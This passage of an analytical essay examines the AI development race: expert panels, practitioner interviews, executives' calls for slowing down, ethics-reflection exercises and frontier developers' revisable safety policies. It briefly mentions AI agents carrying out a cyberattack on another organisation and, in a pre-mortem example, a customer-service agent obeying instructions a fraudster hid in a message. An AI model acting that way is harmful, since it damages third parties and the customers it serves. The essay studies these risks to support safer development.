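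The panel is also not fully independent of the mathematical models. Many of the paper's co-authors served as panellists, and one co-author, The Anh Han, helped build the evolutionary models and run the race experiment. Saeri and colleagues cite Armstrong and colleagues' model in discussing why developers underinvest in safety. An expert who fears a race because of the models adds little evidence that the models are right.

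The Delphi procedure can make a group agree more without making it more accurate. One panellist changed their scores after colleagues' comments convinced them that cutting corners could cause quite severe harms, which may reflect either learning or group pressure. After three rounds, the experts still disagreed strongly about the probability of a catastrophe. They answered before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, so the study doesn't show how that incident changed expert opinion.

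### Practitioners with a concern

The experts mostly described other people's workplaces, but for *It's About Power*, Widder and colleagues (2023) surveyed 115 people who build software and interviewed 21 about their own ethical concerns. These ranged from simple bugs to whether their industry should exist. Many had noticed a problem but lacked the power to fix it, because of insecurity in their own lives and their employers' incentives. This matters for attempts to make developers more thoughtful, since another ethics course may do little for someone who already sees the danger but can't afford to lose their job.

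Rank affects who can object. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (Do-Ngoc and Carmel, 2026) cites work by Widder and colleagues that found some members of a development team are freer to criticise than others. It also cites research on ethics specialists inside companies, who are often only partly connected to important decisions.

Malone-Gawu (2025) describes similar obstacles in *Beyond the Algorithm*, based on interviews with nine people who build, manage or regulate AI systems. The interviews were mainly about social bias. Interviewees described organisations that put speed and efficiency before ethical reflection, and they often had to justify work on fairness against deadlines, budgets and performance targets. They began projects meaning to design responsibly, but vague policies and rapid development weakened those intentions. Several wanted binding standards like those in the European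 Union's AI Act as a safeguard.

Deadlines are not proof of a race, though. A company with no competitors would still prefer to finish a project sooner and more cheaply, and so would a hospital or a police force. The practitioners can reliably describe the pressure they feel, but they may not know how much of it comes from their employer's rivals.

Do-Ngoc and Carmel interviewed 14 people working on AI to combat human trafficking, in law enforcement, research, companies and support for survivors. They found that some ethical concerns shaped the finished systems but others were narrowed, postponed or dropped, even though commercial rivalry should matter less in a field whose members broadly share a purpose.

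Do-Ngoc and Carmel argue that a concern has to get through four stages. Somebody must notice it, judge it important, be in a position to act on it, and get it built into the system or the rules for using it. It can fail at the first stage because it looks like a technical matter. For example, some features of escort advertisements that developers use as signs of trafficking also appear in advertisements for consensual sex work. A developer may treat this as a question of data quality, even though a mistake could put an innocent person under surveillance. If they are right, slowing the race would give developers more time but would not by itself make them notice such concerns.

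Interviews like these can show how a concern gets lost, but not how often. Neither study set out to examine frontier developers, and the samples are small. Do-Ngoc and Carmel found six of their 14 interviewees through professional connections and five through referrals. Interviewees may also find it easier to blame a deadline than to admit they didn't care enough. A better test would compare teams with close rivals to similar teams without them, and count how many safety concerns led to a change in the product.

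### Hassabis and Amodei at Davos

The heads of two frontier developers discussed slowing down at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a slightly slower pace might be good, so that "we can get this right societally". Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied, "I would prefer that", according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

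In another appearance, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked Hassabis whether he would advocate pausing the development of bigger models, if all the other big AI companies were willing, to give regulation and society time to catch up. "I think so," he answered. New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) records him adding that he had always dreamed of developers collaborating scientifically as AGI drew near. His support for a pause goes further than Amodei's stated preference for a slower pace.

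Both men said they could not slow down alone. Hassabis thought slowing down would take international collaboration. Amodei blamed "geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace" (Observer, *Dario Amodei Challenges Jensen Huang’s Vision of Global A.I. Integration*, 2026) and thought an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He may be right about enforcement, but his reason for not slowing down also assumes China is racing towards the same goal, which Rendall and colleagues doubt.

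Transformer concluded that the executives were trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, but their words, like Russell's testimony, fit the coordination game just as well. Chang's question came close to distinguishing the two, because she asked Hassabis to assume that the others were willing to pause. But she asked whether he would advocate a pause, not whether Google DeepMind would keep to one if it could secretly break it.

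Such statements call for caution for another reason. In both games, a developer does better when its rival holds back, whatever it does itself, so even a developer that fully intends to race gains by persuading its rivals to slow down. Saying "we would stop if you did" is easy, and it may be useful to a developer whether or not it is sincere.

Amodei's remark committed him to little. In the same session, he said that Anthropic built models that were good at coding and AI research in order to produce the next generation and "speed up the loop", as Hindustan Times' *WEF 2026* (2026) reports. His conduct can't confirm his stated preference, but it isn't necessarily hypocritical, because racing is the best response in both games if the others are racing.

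There is some evidence that Hassabis was sincere. Before Davos, he had told an interviewer that slower progress "may be a good thing", according to Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*. A chief executive also takes a small risk by telling investors and customers that his industry is moving too fast. Neither point shows what he would give up for a slower pace.

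### The researchers who left Anthropic

Resigning is a bigger step than making a remark at a conference. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, announced that he was leaving. He wrote that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives", according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*. Jon Benton, who had quit Anthropic shortly before, accused AI companies of "underinvesting in safety", Business Standard reports.

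Coxon is a particularly useful witness because he had seen both companies from the inside. He also left the industry, as The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* notes, so he was not criticising one developer while working for its rival. His resignation is good evidence that he believed what he wrote, but much weaker evidence that he was right about the danger, because that depends on technical questions that equally sincere colleagues may answer differently.

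We also hear mainly from people who leave in protest. Researchers who think the company is being careful have little reason to say so publicly, and some who are worried may keep quiet because they need the salary. We therefore can't infer from two resignations what most of Anthropic's researchers believe.

Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads alignment science there, wrote that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. This is awkward for a senior employee to say in public, so it is more likely to be what he believes.

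Hubinger and Coxon seem to have disagreed mainly about what a worried person should do. A safety researcher who leaves stops contributing to the race but also gives up any chance to make the company's next model safer. Other employees who stayed in the industry signed the 2026 letter asking for pacing. Pachocki similarly argued that OpenAI preserved its influence by staying at the frontier. The argument is somewhat stronger for a safety researcher than for a company, because a researcher who stays speeds up the race less.

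### The executives' agreement and its critics

Within days of Coxon's announcement, Amodei published an essay calling for slower progress, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Hassabis backed him. Business Standard reports that Amodei had not thought slowing down made much sense in 2023, because models were too weak to act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. He said current models provide much more evidence of how they can fail.

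The evidence had certainly changed, but Anthropic had also become an enormously valuable company, with far more to protect than in 2023. An article from The Conversation, reprinted by EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), asked in its headline whether the executives wanted a safety pause or a "strategic retreat". A company in the lead might like a slowdown that preserves its lead, while one that has fallen behind might like time to catch up. All of them might welcome an excuse to spend less on data centres. A selfish motive is so easy to find for each company that finding one doesn't tell us much.

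Lobbying is more revealing, because companies pay for it and aim it at particular laws. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said technology companies had a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Axios reports that he pointed to OpenAI's attempts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI says it is working on safeguards that governments don't yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. It may also have opposed those particular proposals while favouring audits in principle. But a company that wants restraint only if its rivals are restrained too should welcome a well-designed law that covers them all, so its record on such laws is a fair test of whether it means what it says.

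Executives also disagree about how to gain time. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied for looser limits on exporting AI chips, and the Trump administration eased them. Amodei argued at Davos that the looser limits left less time to understand the technology, and compared selling the chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Both positions suit the speaker's company, because Nvidia earns money from chips whoever wins the race, and Anthropic would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer of them.

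The Trump administration rejected a slowdown more openly than most of the developers did. Trump said that "very negative forces" were raising exaggerated concerns, according to The Times of Israel. His Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the United States could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause". That statement alone would fit the coordination game, in which a reliable Chinese pause would remove the reason to race. But Bessent added that if China pulled ahead on AI, "nothing else matters". Someone who believes that may want a lead as insurance even if China agrees to pause, and would need very strong proof that China had stopped.

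## Exercises that ask developers to reflect, and whether they work

A developer that can't slow its rivals can still stop to think about its own next step. Reflection here means a deliberate exercise in which developers ask what their system may do to others, and whether and how to build it. It can't remove the pressure to race, but it may help with the simpler problem that people working to a deadline may never ask these questions.

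### How the main methods work

Responsible innovation is the broadest method. Three researchers, Stilgoe, Owen and Macnaghten, set out its four parts in 2013, and the ASU Future of Being Human initiative's *Responsible Innovation and Responsible AI in an Era of Accelerated AI Development* (2025) summarises them:

- **Anticipate.** Work through what the technology might do, including effects nobody intends.
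- **Reflect.** Question one's own assumptions and motives, such as whether the team is building something only because it can.
- **Include.** Bring in outside experts, the public and the people the technology will affect.
- **Respond.** Change course in the light of what the other three turn up.

British research councils adopted a similar list around 2014 to guide the scientists they fund. The fourth part, changing the plan in response, is the hardest to guarantee, because a team can anticipate, reflect and consult without the authority to change anything.

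A pre-mortem is much narrower and takes about an hour. The psychologist Gary Klein popularised it in 2007. Before a team commits to a plan, the leader asks everyone to imagine that the project has already failed badly. Each person silently writes down reasons for the failure, and they take turns reading them out. This lets people who would otherwise seem disloyal for doubting the plan show how clever they are by finding a flaw in it. Klein cited a 1989 experiment in which people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain than when they treated it as merely possible, though more reasons don't necessarily make a better plan.

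Impact statements come much later. In 2020 NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began to require authors to discuss the possible good and bad effects of their work on society. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) explains that the conference could not reject a paper solely because of its statement. But it could reject one on ethical grounds, and reviewers could send worrying papers to a separate group of ethics reviewers. Authors were understandably confused about what the statement was for.

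Stanford University requires researchers to complete its Ethics and Society Review before they can receive a grant from its main AI funding programme. The researchers describe the risks their project poses to society and how they will reduce them, and a panel of academics from several disciplines responds.

| Method | Who does it | When | Power to change the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible innovation | Researchers, with outsiders | Throughout a project | Only what managers or funders allow |
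| Pre-mortem | The project team | After planning, before committing | Whatever the team's leader has |
| NeurIPS statement | A paper's authors | When submitting the paper | Very little, as the research is finished |
| Stanford's review | Researchers and a panel | Before the grant arrives | The panel can hold up the money |

### A pre-mortem on a customer-service agent

Suppose an online shop has built an AI agent to answer customers' messages. The team plans to give it access to every customer's account on Monday, so it can issue refunds, change delivery addresses and close accounts. The team expects about 1,000 such changes a day. In testing, the agent handled 600 requests without making a wrong change.

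The team's leader gathers six people, including someone from customer support, who will have to deal with the complaints. She tells them that it is six months later, and that the company has switched the agent off and apologised to its customers. They have five minutes to write down why. When they read out their answers, the list includes these:

- A fraudster hid instructions in a message, and the agent sent another customer's order to the fraudster's address.
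- A customer wrote "please close this", meaning a complaint, and the agent closed the account.
- Nobody noticed for three weeks, because the team was counting how many requests the agent completed, not how many it got right.
- Support staff had no way to reopen a closed account.

The third reason requires the team to look at its test results again. If a system makes no mistakes in *n* independent tests, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it gives the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. Here 3/600 is 0.5%, which would mean 5 wrong changes a day, or 105 customers over three weeks. The rule doesn't cover the fraudsters, because they search for requests the system gets wrong instead of sending random ones.

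So the team changes its decision. On Monday the agent gets permission to read accounts and draft refunds and closures, but for 30 days staff must approve each draft. Address changes stay off until the team builds a way to confirm them with the customer. Support staff get a button that reopens accounts. If staff find no mistakes in 30,000 drafts, the upper limit on the error rate falls to 3/30,000, or about one wrong change every ten days, and the team can then consider letting the agent act alone.

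Releasing part of the system later than planned is a small act of restraint. The pre-mortem gave the team reasons to delay, but the leader also had to be free to move the date and to pay people to check 1,000 drafts a day. If she had promised investors a full launch on Monday, the team might not have acted on the same list.

### From a feeling to a decision

Studies of reflection measure very different things. From weakest to strongest, an exercise might lead developers to:

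1. feel that they have reflected more
2. list more possible harms
3. change a design
4. delay a system, limit it or drop it.

The order reflects how close each outcome comes to protecting people. It is only a rough guide, because a design change can be trivial, and listing one well-chosen harm may be more useful than listing ten obvious ones.

Reflection exercises change how developers feel more easily than they change anything else. *PerspectiveCoach* (Olson, Guzmán and Kunneman, 2026) tested a chatbot on 18 front-end developers, who build the parts of software that users see. Each developer pretended to work for a large social media company and read a real complaint about the online harassment of Muslim women during Eid. Over five rounds, the chatbot asked them to restate the complaint in their own words and told them how to improve. The session took about 45 minutes.

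Afterwards, the developers rated the chatbot 4.68 out of 5 on average for helping them reflect on their own design decisions and 4.74 for helping them consider other perspectives. These ratings are very high, but the study had no comparison group, and the first question is odd because the task didn't involve designing anything. The developers may well have been generous because they had just spent 45 minutes with a friendly, encouraging tutor.

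The developers' writing is less encouraging. Its wording overlapped more with the original complaint by the last attempt, but a measure of similarity in meaning showed no clear improvement, and only about half of the developers scored higher on it. Olson and colleagues also asked four pairs of people from a research group to restate each other's bad experiences with software. The pairs' first attempts matched the original more closely than the developers' first attempts with the chatbot did. This isn't a fair comparison of people and chatbots, because the pairs were describing different events and spoke in person or, in one case, online. Still, it suggests that developers might understand users more easily by talking to them.

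In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) took a slower approach based on how early monastic communities made decisions together. Participants read about an AI application, write down the risks they see, and choose the most important. They do the same for recommendations. They sit in a circle and take turns reading their choices aloud, without explaining them, while the others write down what they hear. Each person then picks one recommendation that somebody else made. In the full version, small groups combine and rank the results.

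The researchers tried this with 13 employees of a company in Milan, 20 people at an international workshop on AI ethics and 15 university students. The company's session lasted four hours, and the other two lasted 90 minutes and left out the final ranking. None of the three sessions had a control group.

The employees rated their comfort at 4.8 out of 5 and how well the exercise stimulated ethical reflection at 4.2. They discussed a virtual assistant that their own company was building, and several wrote about it with real feeling. The workshop participants discussed an invented university tutor and tended to rely on stock phrases from AI ethics, such as "human in the loop". Crafa and Scantamburlo thought the topic might have seemed more theoretical to the workshop participants. This is only a plausible guess, because the groups were small and differed in many ways, but it fits what other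 researchers found when they tried to get developers to list harms.

### Listing more harms

The NeurIPS requirement produced by far the largest collection of written reflections. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) analysed the statements in all 1,898 papers from the 2020 conference. The statements averaged 169 words, and half were no longer than 138. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, some by writing only "Not applicable".

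Authors were more willing to engage when their work was close to practical use. They opted out in a quarter of the papers on theory, but in only 1% of those on the social aspects of machine learning. The rules let authors skip the discussion if their work was very theoretical, so it is mildly encouraging that three quarters of the theory papers included one.

Authors also tended to emphasize the positive. Statements used synonyms of "positive" an average of 4.6 times and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. Word counts are a crude measure, since a statement can use negative words to explain that there is no cause for concern. But Nanayakkara and colleagues, who read 300 randomly chosen statements closely, also found some that listed only benefits. Authors have an incentive to stress benefits when they are trying to get a paper accepted.

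Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers in which most had spent less than two hours on their statements, and respondents described the requirement as a burden. In 2021, NeurIPS replaced the separate statement with a checklist on which authors report whether they have discussed possible negative effects on society.

The longest statement, at 4,337 words, was in OpenAI's paper on the language model GPT-3. OpenAI had clearly thought about what might go wrong, and it went on to build more capable models, including GPT-4. This shows that the second outcome can happen without the fourth, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's reflection was insincere.

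The 2020 statements can't show how often reflection stopped a project, because the collection contains only papers that the conference accepted. If researchers thought hard about the consequences and abandoned their work, that work would be missing from it.

A newer experiment tested whether a better prompt makes developers notice more concerns. For *"I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model"* (RAI stands for responsible AI), Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025) first spent about 22 hours watching meetings and talking to staff at an organisation trying to introduce responsible AI practices. Its governance team had provided templates, training and personal help, but many data scientists did the minimum. When the researchers asked one of them about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately replied, "there are no responsible AI concerns for this project". The researchers suspected that staff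 had heard so many stories about biased hiring and policing software that they thought responsible AI had nothing to do with them.

So they built a system that writes "sticky stories" about the developer's own project. It works through kinds of harm and the people who might suffer them, including people the developer would probably overlook. It then rewrites the results to be more surprising, concrete and severe. In one story, software that predicts when lifts need maintenance puts off repairs to the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The one disabled employee who depends on the lift is then trapped for hours.

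In the experiment, 29 practitioners each completed two sections of a Microsoft assessment form about their own projects. They did the first section without stories. For the second, the researchers gave some of them two sticky stories and the others two plain stories of similar length.

| Average per person | Plain stories: first, then second section | Sticky stories: first, then second section |
|---|---|---|
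| Minutes spent | 7.5, then 8.3 | 5.4, then 16.6 |
| Harms listed | 1.5, then 1.3 | 1.3, then 2.3 |
| Kinds of harm not listed before | 1.2, then 0.3 | 0.8, then 1.4 |

The sticky stories clearly got more attention. Everyone did the section without stories first, so practice or tiredness could explain some of the change between sections. But the researchers randomly assigned people to the two kinds of story, so the comparison between the two groups' second sections is much stronger.

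The gain is still modest in absolute terms. In the second section, people with sticky stories spent about eight minutes longer than those with plain ones and listed one more harm. They found more than four times as many new kinds of harm. They had named fewer kinds in the first section, which left more to find, but the difference remained when the researchers took the first section into account. Over both sections, they named about 2.2 kinds on average, compared with 1.5 for the other group.

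Nobody checked whether the extra harms were likely or important. In a separate assessment, done mostly by an AI model, 89% of the sticky stories were rated relevant to the application, compared with 98% of the plain ones. Nahar and colleagues say some of the sticky stories were overly dramatic. A vivid story could lead a team to focus on a rare accident and ignore a dull but much more common fault. The form also covered only fairness, so we can infer little from the results about how well a frontier developer would anticipate a cyberattack by its own agents.

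The stories seemed to have little effect on the five participants who already cared about responsible AI, and more on the others. P17, who worked on code generation, began by saying "I don't really believe in it, to be honest". After reading the stories, P17 still found one very implausible, but agreed that a model could work worse for programmers who don't write in English. This is a real fault that the team could fix, and P17 had thought of it as a technical matter unrelated to ethics.

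### Making a different choice

Codes of ethics are the easiest way to encourage reflection, but the best-known test of one found no effect. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) gave 11 short dilemmas to 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Each dilemma offered two possible actions and the option of being unsure. The researchers told about half the participants that their imaginary employer's culture was based on the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, and showed them a short version of the code. They told the others only that the company had strong ethical standards.

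The two groups did not differ significantly on any dilemma. The result was the same when the researchers counted only those students in the first group who had opened the full code or spent at least 30 seconds on the page about the company.

*On the Efficiency of Ethics as a Governing Tool for Artificial Intelligence* (2022) cites this experiment to support the view that guidelines alone don't affect professionals' decisions, but the experiment doesn't support so strong a claim. With 49 professionals in one group and 56 in the other, a simple comparison would reliably detect only a difference of at least about 27 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. The comparison group had also heard about strong ethical standards, which may have affected their decisions too. McNamara and colleagues list six earlier studies in other fields in which people made fewer unethical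 decisions when there was a code, and two that found no significant effect. It is fair to conclude that showing developers a code is unlikely to transform their choices.

One of the dilemmas resembled "Dieselgate", the scandal in which Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests and reduced a car's pollution only during them. By the paper's counts, 42 of the 105 professionals were willing to build such software, compared with 12 of the 63 students. Yet 100 of the professionals had said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation. At least 37 of them must therefore have said this and still been willing to build the cheating software, so asking developers whether they care about ethics seems to be a poor way to predict what they will do.

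None of the 19 students who mentioned the Dieselgate story would build the software. This may mean that a memorable example works better than a list of principles, which is also the idea behind sticky stories. But the researchers didn't control which students knew about Dieselgate. Those who follow such news may be more scrupulous to begin with, or may have recognised the answer the researchers wanted.

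These choices were imaginary, and nobody lost anything by refusing. A little evidence comes from real projects. In 2021, Michael Bernstein and the other founders of Stanford's review reported on its first year, in which the panel considered 41 proposals. The panel most often raised harm to minority groups, the need to involve a wider range of people, possible misuse, and who was missing from the data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again.

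That is the third outcome on the scale, a better result than any of the shorter exercises can show. But it relies on what researchers said about themselves, and a researcher who hopes for another grant from the same programme has a reason to be polite. "Influenced" could also mean anything from a new sentence to a new research question, and there was no comparison with similar projects that had no review. The review still has advantages over the NeurIPS statement, because it takes place before the work starts and researchers have something to gain from completing it.

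The session in Milan was also well timed, because eleven managers were trying out the virtual assistant and the company planned to give it to all its employees if the trial went well. The participants strongly agreed that a committee from several disciplines should monitor the assistant's quality. Crafa and Scantamburlo report that the company used the results to inform later development, but they don't say which recommendations it followed or what it would have done without them.

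Two months later, Nahar and colleagues emailed 25 of their participants to ask whether they had changed anything, and nine replied. The six who had seen sticky stories all described concrete changes, such as recruiting a wider range of people for data collection or adding safety checks before using data for training. One also said the team had updated its terms and conditions, which may protect the company more than its users. Of the three who had seen plain stories, one reported a vague intention, one a plan for later, and one no change. Nahar and colleagues rightly say that nine replies are too few for statistics. People who had made changes were also more likely to reply.

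### Delaying or dropping a system

None of these trials of codes, stories, chatbots and moral exercises counted how many systems developers delayed or dropped. That is the strongest outcome and the one that matters most in a race, yet it has the least evidence. Stanford's review could have held up a grant, but its main results are about how researchers felt.

One reason is that a researcher can time a one-hour session much more easily than follow fifty companies for a year. Another is that the exercises mostly go to people who couldn't make the decision. *Ethics in the Software Development Process* (2020) argues that whether a company should build a particular tool at all is a question of business ethics, which lies beyond the development team. This division of labour is sensible if managers do ask the question, but otherwise the exercise helps a team to build more carefully something that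 nobody has decided should exist. In interviews by Widder and colleagues, developers often saw a problem but lacked the power to fix it, which suggests that this happens.

The trials also left out competition, since no participant stood to lose a customer or a prize to a rival by taking more time. The Milan session came closest to real commercial pressure. One participant there wrote on a worksheet of a great desire to prove that the AI was useful, and of an expectation that was sometimes very heavy and "prevents one from thinking about risks or alternatives". This is one person's note, but if the feeling is common, pressure may keep people from having worries in the first place, as well as stop them from acting on the ones they have. In that case, an exercise might be most useful to developers under heavy pressure, even though they would find it hardest to fit in.

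Reflection by a single developer may not be enough in a race. In the simple two-player games, one unworried developer is enough to keep both racing, so a developer that reflects alone may become more worried without slowing down. This gives developers a reason to reflect together, or at least to share what they find. The shop with the customer-service agent could reduce the danger alone because the danger came from its own product, but a developer that fears a catastrophe from a rival's system can't remove that danger by improving its own system.

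Researchers could test this quite cheaply by extending the race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han, which pays pairs of strangers to choose between Safe and Unsafe moves. They could ask neither player, one player or both players to do a short pre-mortem first, and show some of them what the other had written. If only the pairs who shared their answers played more safely, communication would matter more than private reflection. A field trial would be harder but more convincing. A large company could randomly choose which of its teams do a pre-mortem before launch, with managers committed in advance to reading the results. It would then record every delay, limit and cancellation, and any harm that followed each launch.

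### Paperwork and cover

Critics say that exercises like these turn into paperwork, and there is good evidence that this happens. At the organisation that Nahar and colleagues observed, one data scientist skipped the parts of a template about fairness and filled in only what helped with her immediate task. One team completed its assessment forms after the work was done, purely to show clients that it had complied.

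A more serious charge is that the paperwork is useful to the company because it changes nothing. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025) notes that codes and frameworks often lack practical guidance, which leaves organisations open to "ethics-washing", or using ethical language to deflect criticism without changing much. Long impact assessments can reassure a regulator who has no time to read them. They can also reassure the developers, who may take more risks because they feel they have dealt with the ethics.

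The ASU Future of Being Human initiative makes a different objection in a report, that responsible innovation is too slow for an AI race. Responsible innovation depends on time to think and a willingness to share information, but racing companies have little time and keep secrets. The report is weak evidence because OpenAI's Deep Research tool drafted it and Andrew Maynard, the initiative's director, edited it. The objection is reasonable for public consultation, which can take months. But a pre-mortem can be done in an hour, so competition doesn't excuse a company from doing one before it gives an agent access to its customers' accounts.

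Defenders can also argue that a half-hearted requirement still prompts some people to reflect. Ashurst and colleagues found that some NeurIPS authors examined the ethics of their work thoroughly, and they point out that the 2020 requirement was a first attempt with little guidance and few examples. Even if most people ignore a document, it can give an employee a reason to refuse an order. Volkswagen's engineers objected to their managers about the emissions software but didn't take their concerns to the authorities. They already knew that something was wrong, but they needed someone outside the chain of command who had to listen.

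Giving reviewers more power would help with that, but when money or publication depends on an ethics statement, authors learn to write what reviewers want to read. People answer more frankly in a private pre-mortem because they face no consequences for what they say, but the lack of consequences also means the plan may not change. One way around this is to keep the discussion private and publish only the decision. A company would record what it planned to release before the exercise, what it released afterwards, and the reason for any difference. Outsiders could then check whether the exercises change anything without reading the engineers' private fears.

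## Written rules and proposals for holding back

A company can also decide well before a launch what would make it hold back, and publish that decision so outsiders can compare it with what the company later does. Frontier developers have made such promises since 2018. In 2026 they began to propose rules that would bind all of them.

According to the mathematical models, such rules need to remove three obstacles. A developer may not trust its rivals to hold back too. It may not be able to see what they are building. And it may lose customers and investment by going slower, even if it trusts its rivals and can see their work.

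### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI published its Charter in April 2018, when it was still a nonprofit laboratory. OpenAI feared that the last stage of work on AGI would become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised to stop competing with and start helping any careful project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

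This is an unusual way to deal with lost profit, because the second-place company gives up the prize instead of taking risks to win it. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this amounts to setting the company's enmity towards one rival to zero, which removes its reason to cut safety.

But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful, whether it shares OpenAI's values and how close it is to AGI, and the Charter doesn't assign anyone outside the company to check. Two companies that each believed they were the more careful one would never help each other. OpenAI has not invoked the promise, and it would lose far more by keeping it today than in 2018, when it had donors rather than shareholders.

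### If-then commitments

Most later promises have been if-then commitments. If a model reaches a stated capability, the developer must have stated safeguards in place before continuing work. Anthropic published the first such commitment, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, Claude Opus 4 became the first Anthropic model to trigger level 3, after tests suggested it might help novices build biological weapons.

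Developers have to test often enough to catch a dangerous ability while it is still emerging. Under OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, drafted in 2023, the company would test at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to the forum post *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. A model with ten times the effective compute of its predecessor would therefore go through at least three rounds of tests, at two, four and eight times. The framework had one danger threshold for releasing a model and another for training it further, which thezvi praised in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*. The training threshold matters because a model can do harm inside the company before any customer sees it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared all had conditions for halting development as well as release.

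The policies also have terms for what happens if a rival ignores such rules:

| Policy | Trigger | Required action | If a rival does not follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | A model becomes dangerous before its safeguards are ready | Pause training or delay release | Anthropic may loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, after consulting governments |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | The same | The same | Anthropic may lower its safeguards if a rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
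| Anthropic, February 2026 | Anthropic sees a serious risk of catastrophe and has a significant lead | Delay development | Anthropic need not pause if it lacks a significant lead |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A model reaches "High" or "Critical" capability | Add safeguards before release and, for Critical, during development too | OpenAI may adjust its rules if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |

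In 2023 Anthropic's example of an emergency that could justify loosening its safety rules was a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. In 2024 an ordinary competitor was enough, because Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to a danger someone else was already creating. If Anthropic loosened its rules for that reason, it would have had to acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate. By 2026 a rival close behind was enough, even if it was doing nothing wrong.

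That condition usually holds. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive wrote that American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so the revised pledge would seldom require a pause. Anthropic now promises only as much safety as its lead allows, like the winner in *Racing to the Precipice*.

Anthropic defended the change by arguing that if one developer paused while others went on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were pressing ahead. In both of the simple games, a developer that holds back alone does get the worst payoff. But a promise to hold back only when in the lead is a poor way to get rivals to stop together. Each developer needs to promise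 to stop if the others do, and each needs a way to check that the others have stopped.

OpenAI's terms are somewhat tighter. Before adjusting its rules in response to a rival's release, it must confirm that the risks have changed, publicly announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause applies only to releases, so it doesn't cover a rival that uses a dangerous model internally. If several companies have clauses like this, one reckless release could lead all of them to loosen their rules.

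The companies also judge themselves. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* reports that, at the time, Anthropic referred serious cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, OpenAI to its leaders and a board committee, and Google DeepMind to internal safety councils. Directors can overrule managers, but they also answer for the company's profits.

### What a revisable promise is worth

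In 2023 Anthropic promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without having defined ASL-4 in the detail it had promised. When Obsolete asked about this, Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. It later added that the current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. The current policy did not include the "warning sign evaluations" Anthropic had originally promised. The main list of revisions didn't mention that Anthropic had dropped the promise, but a marked-up document linked from the same page did.

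Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, had already defended revisable promises. He compared if-then commitments to an early product that a company releases with faults and then improves. He argued that the research needed to justify precise rules could take decades, so before complaining about a lack of rigour, critics should ask how often companies revise their policies and whether they list and eventually resolve the open questions. Karnofsky has since joined Anthropic, but his argument is a good one, because nobody in 2023 knew enough to write a policy that should have lasted unchanged.

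Still, a company can revise a rule because it has learned something or because the rule has become inconvenient, and its rivals can't easily tell which. The timing and direction of the changes offer some evidence. Anthropic changed its ASL-4 promise seven months before releasing the model that would have broken it, which is better than changing it in the same week. But if companies were simply learning, we would expect some revisions to make a pause more likely, and all the changes to Anthropic's terms about rivals have made one less likely.

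Laws have begun to make some promises harder to abandon. California now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI (2026) published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* in May 2026 for this law and the European Union's code of practice. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation and as the document for practices that go beyond the law. The new framework applies to models OpenAI has released, but only in some cases to those it uses internally. Anthropic also has a separate document for California, and with this arrangement a company can put its most ambitious promises in the document that no court will enforce.

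### Safety cases before training

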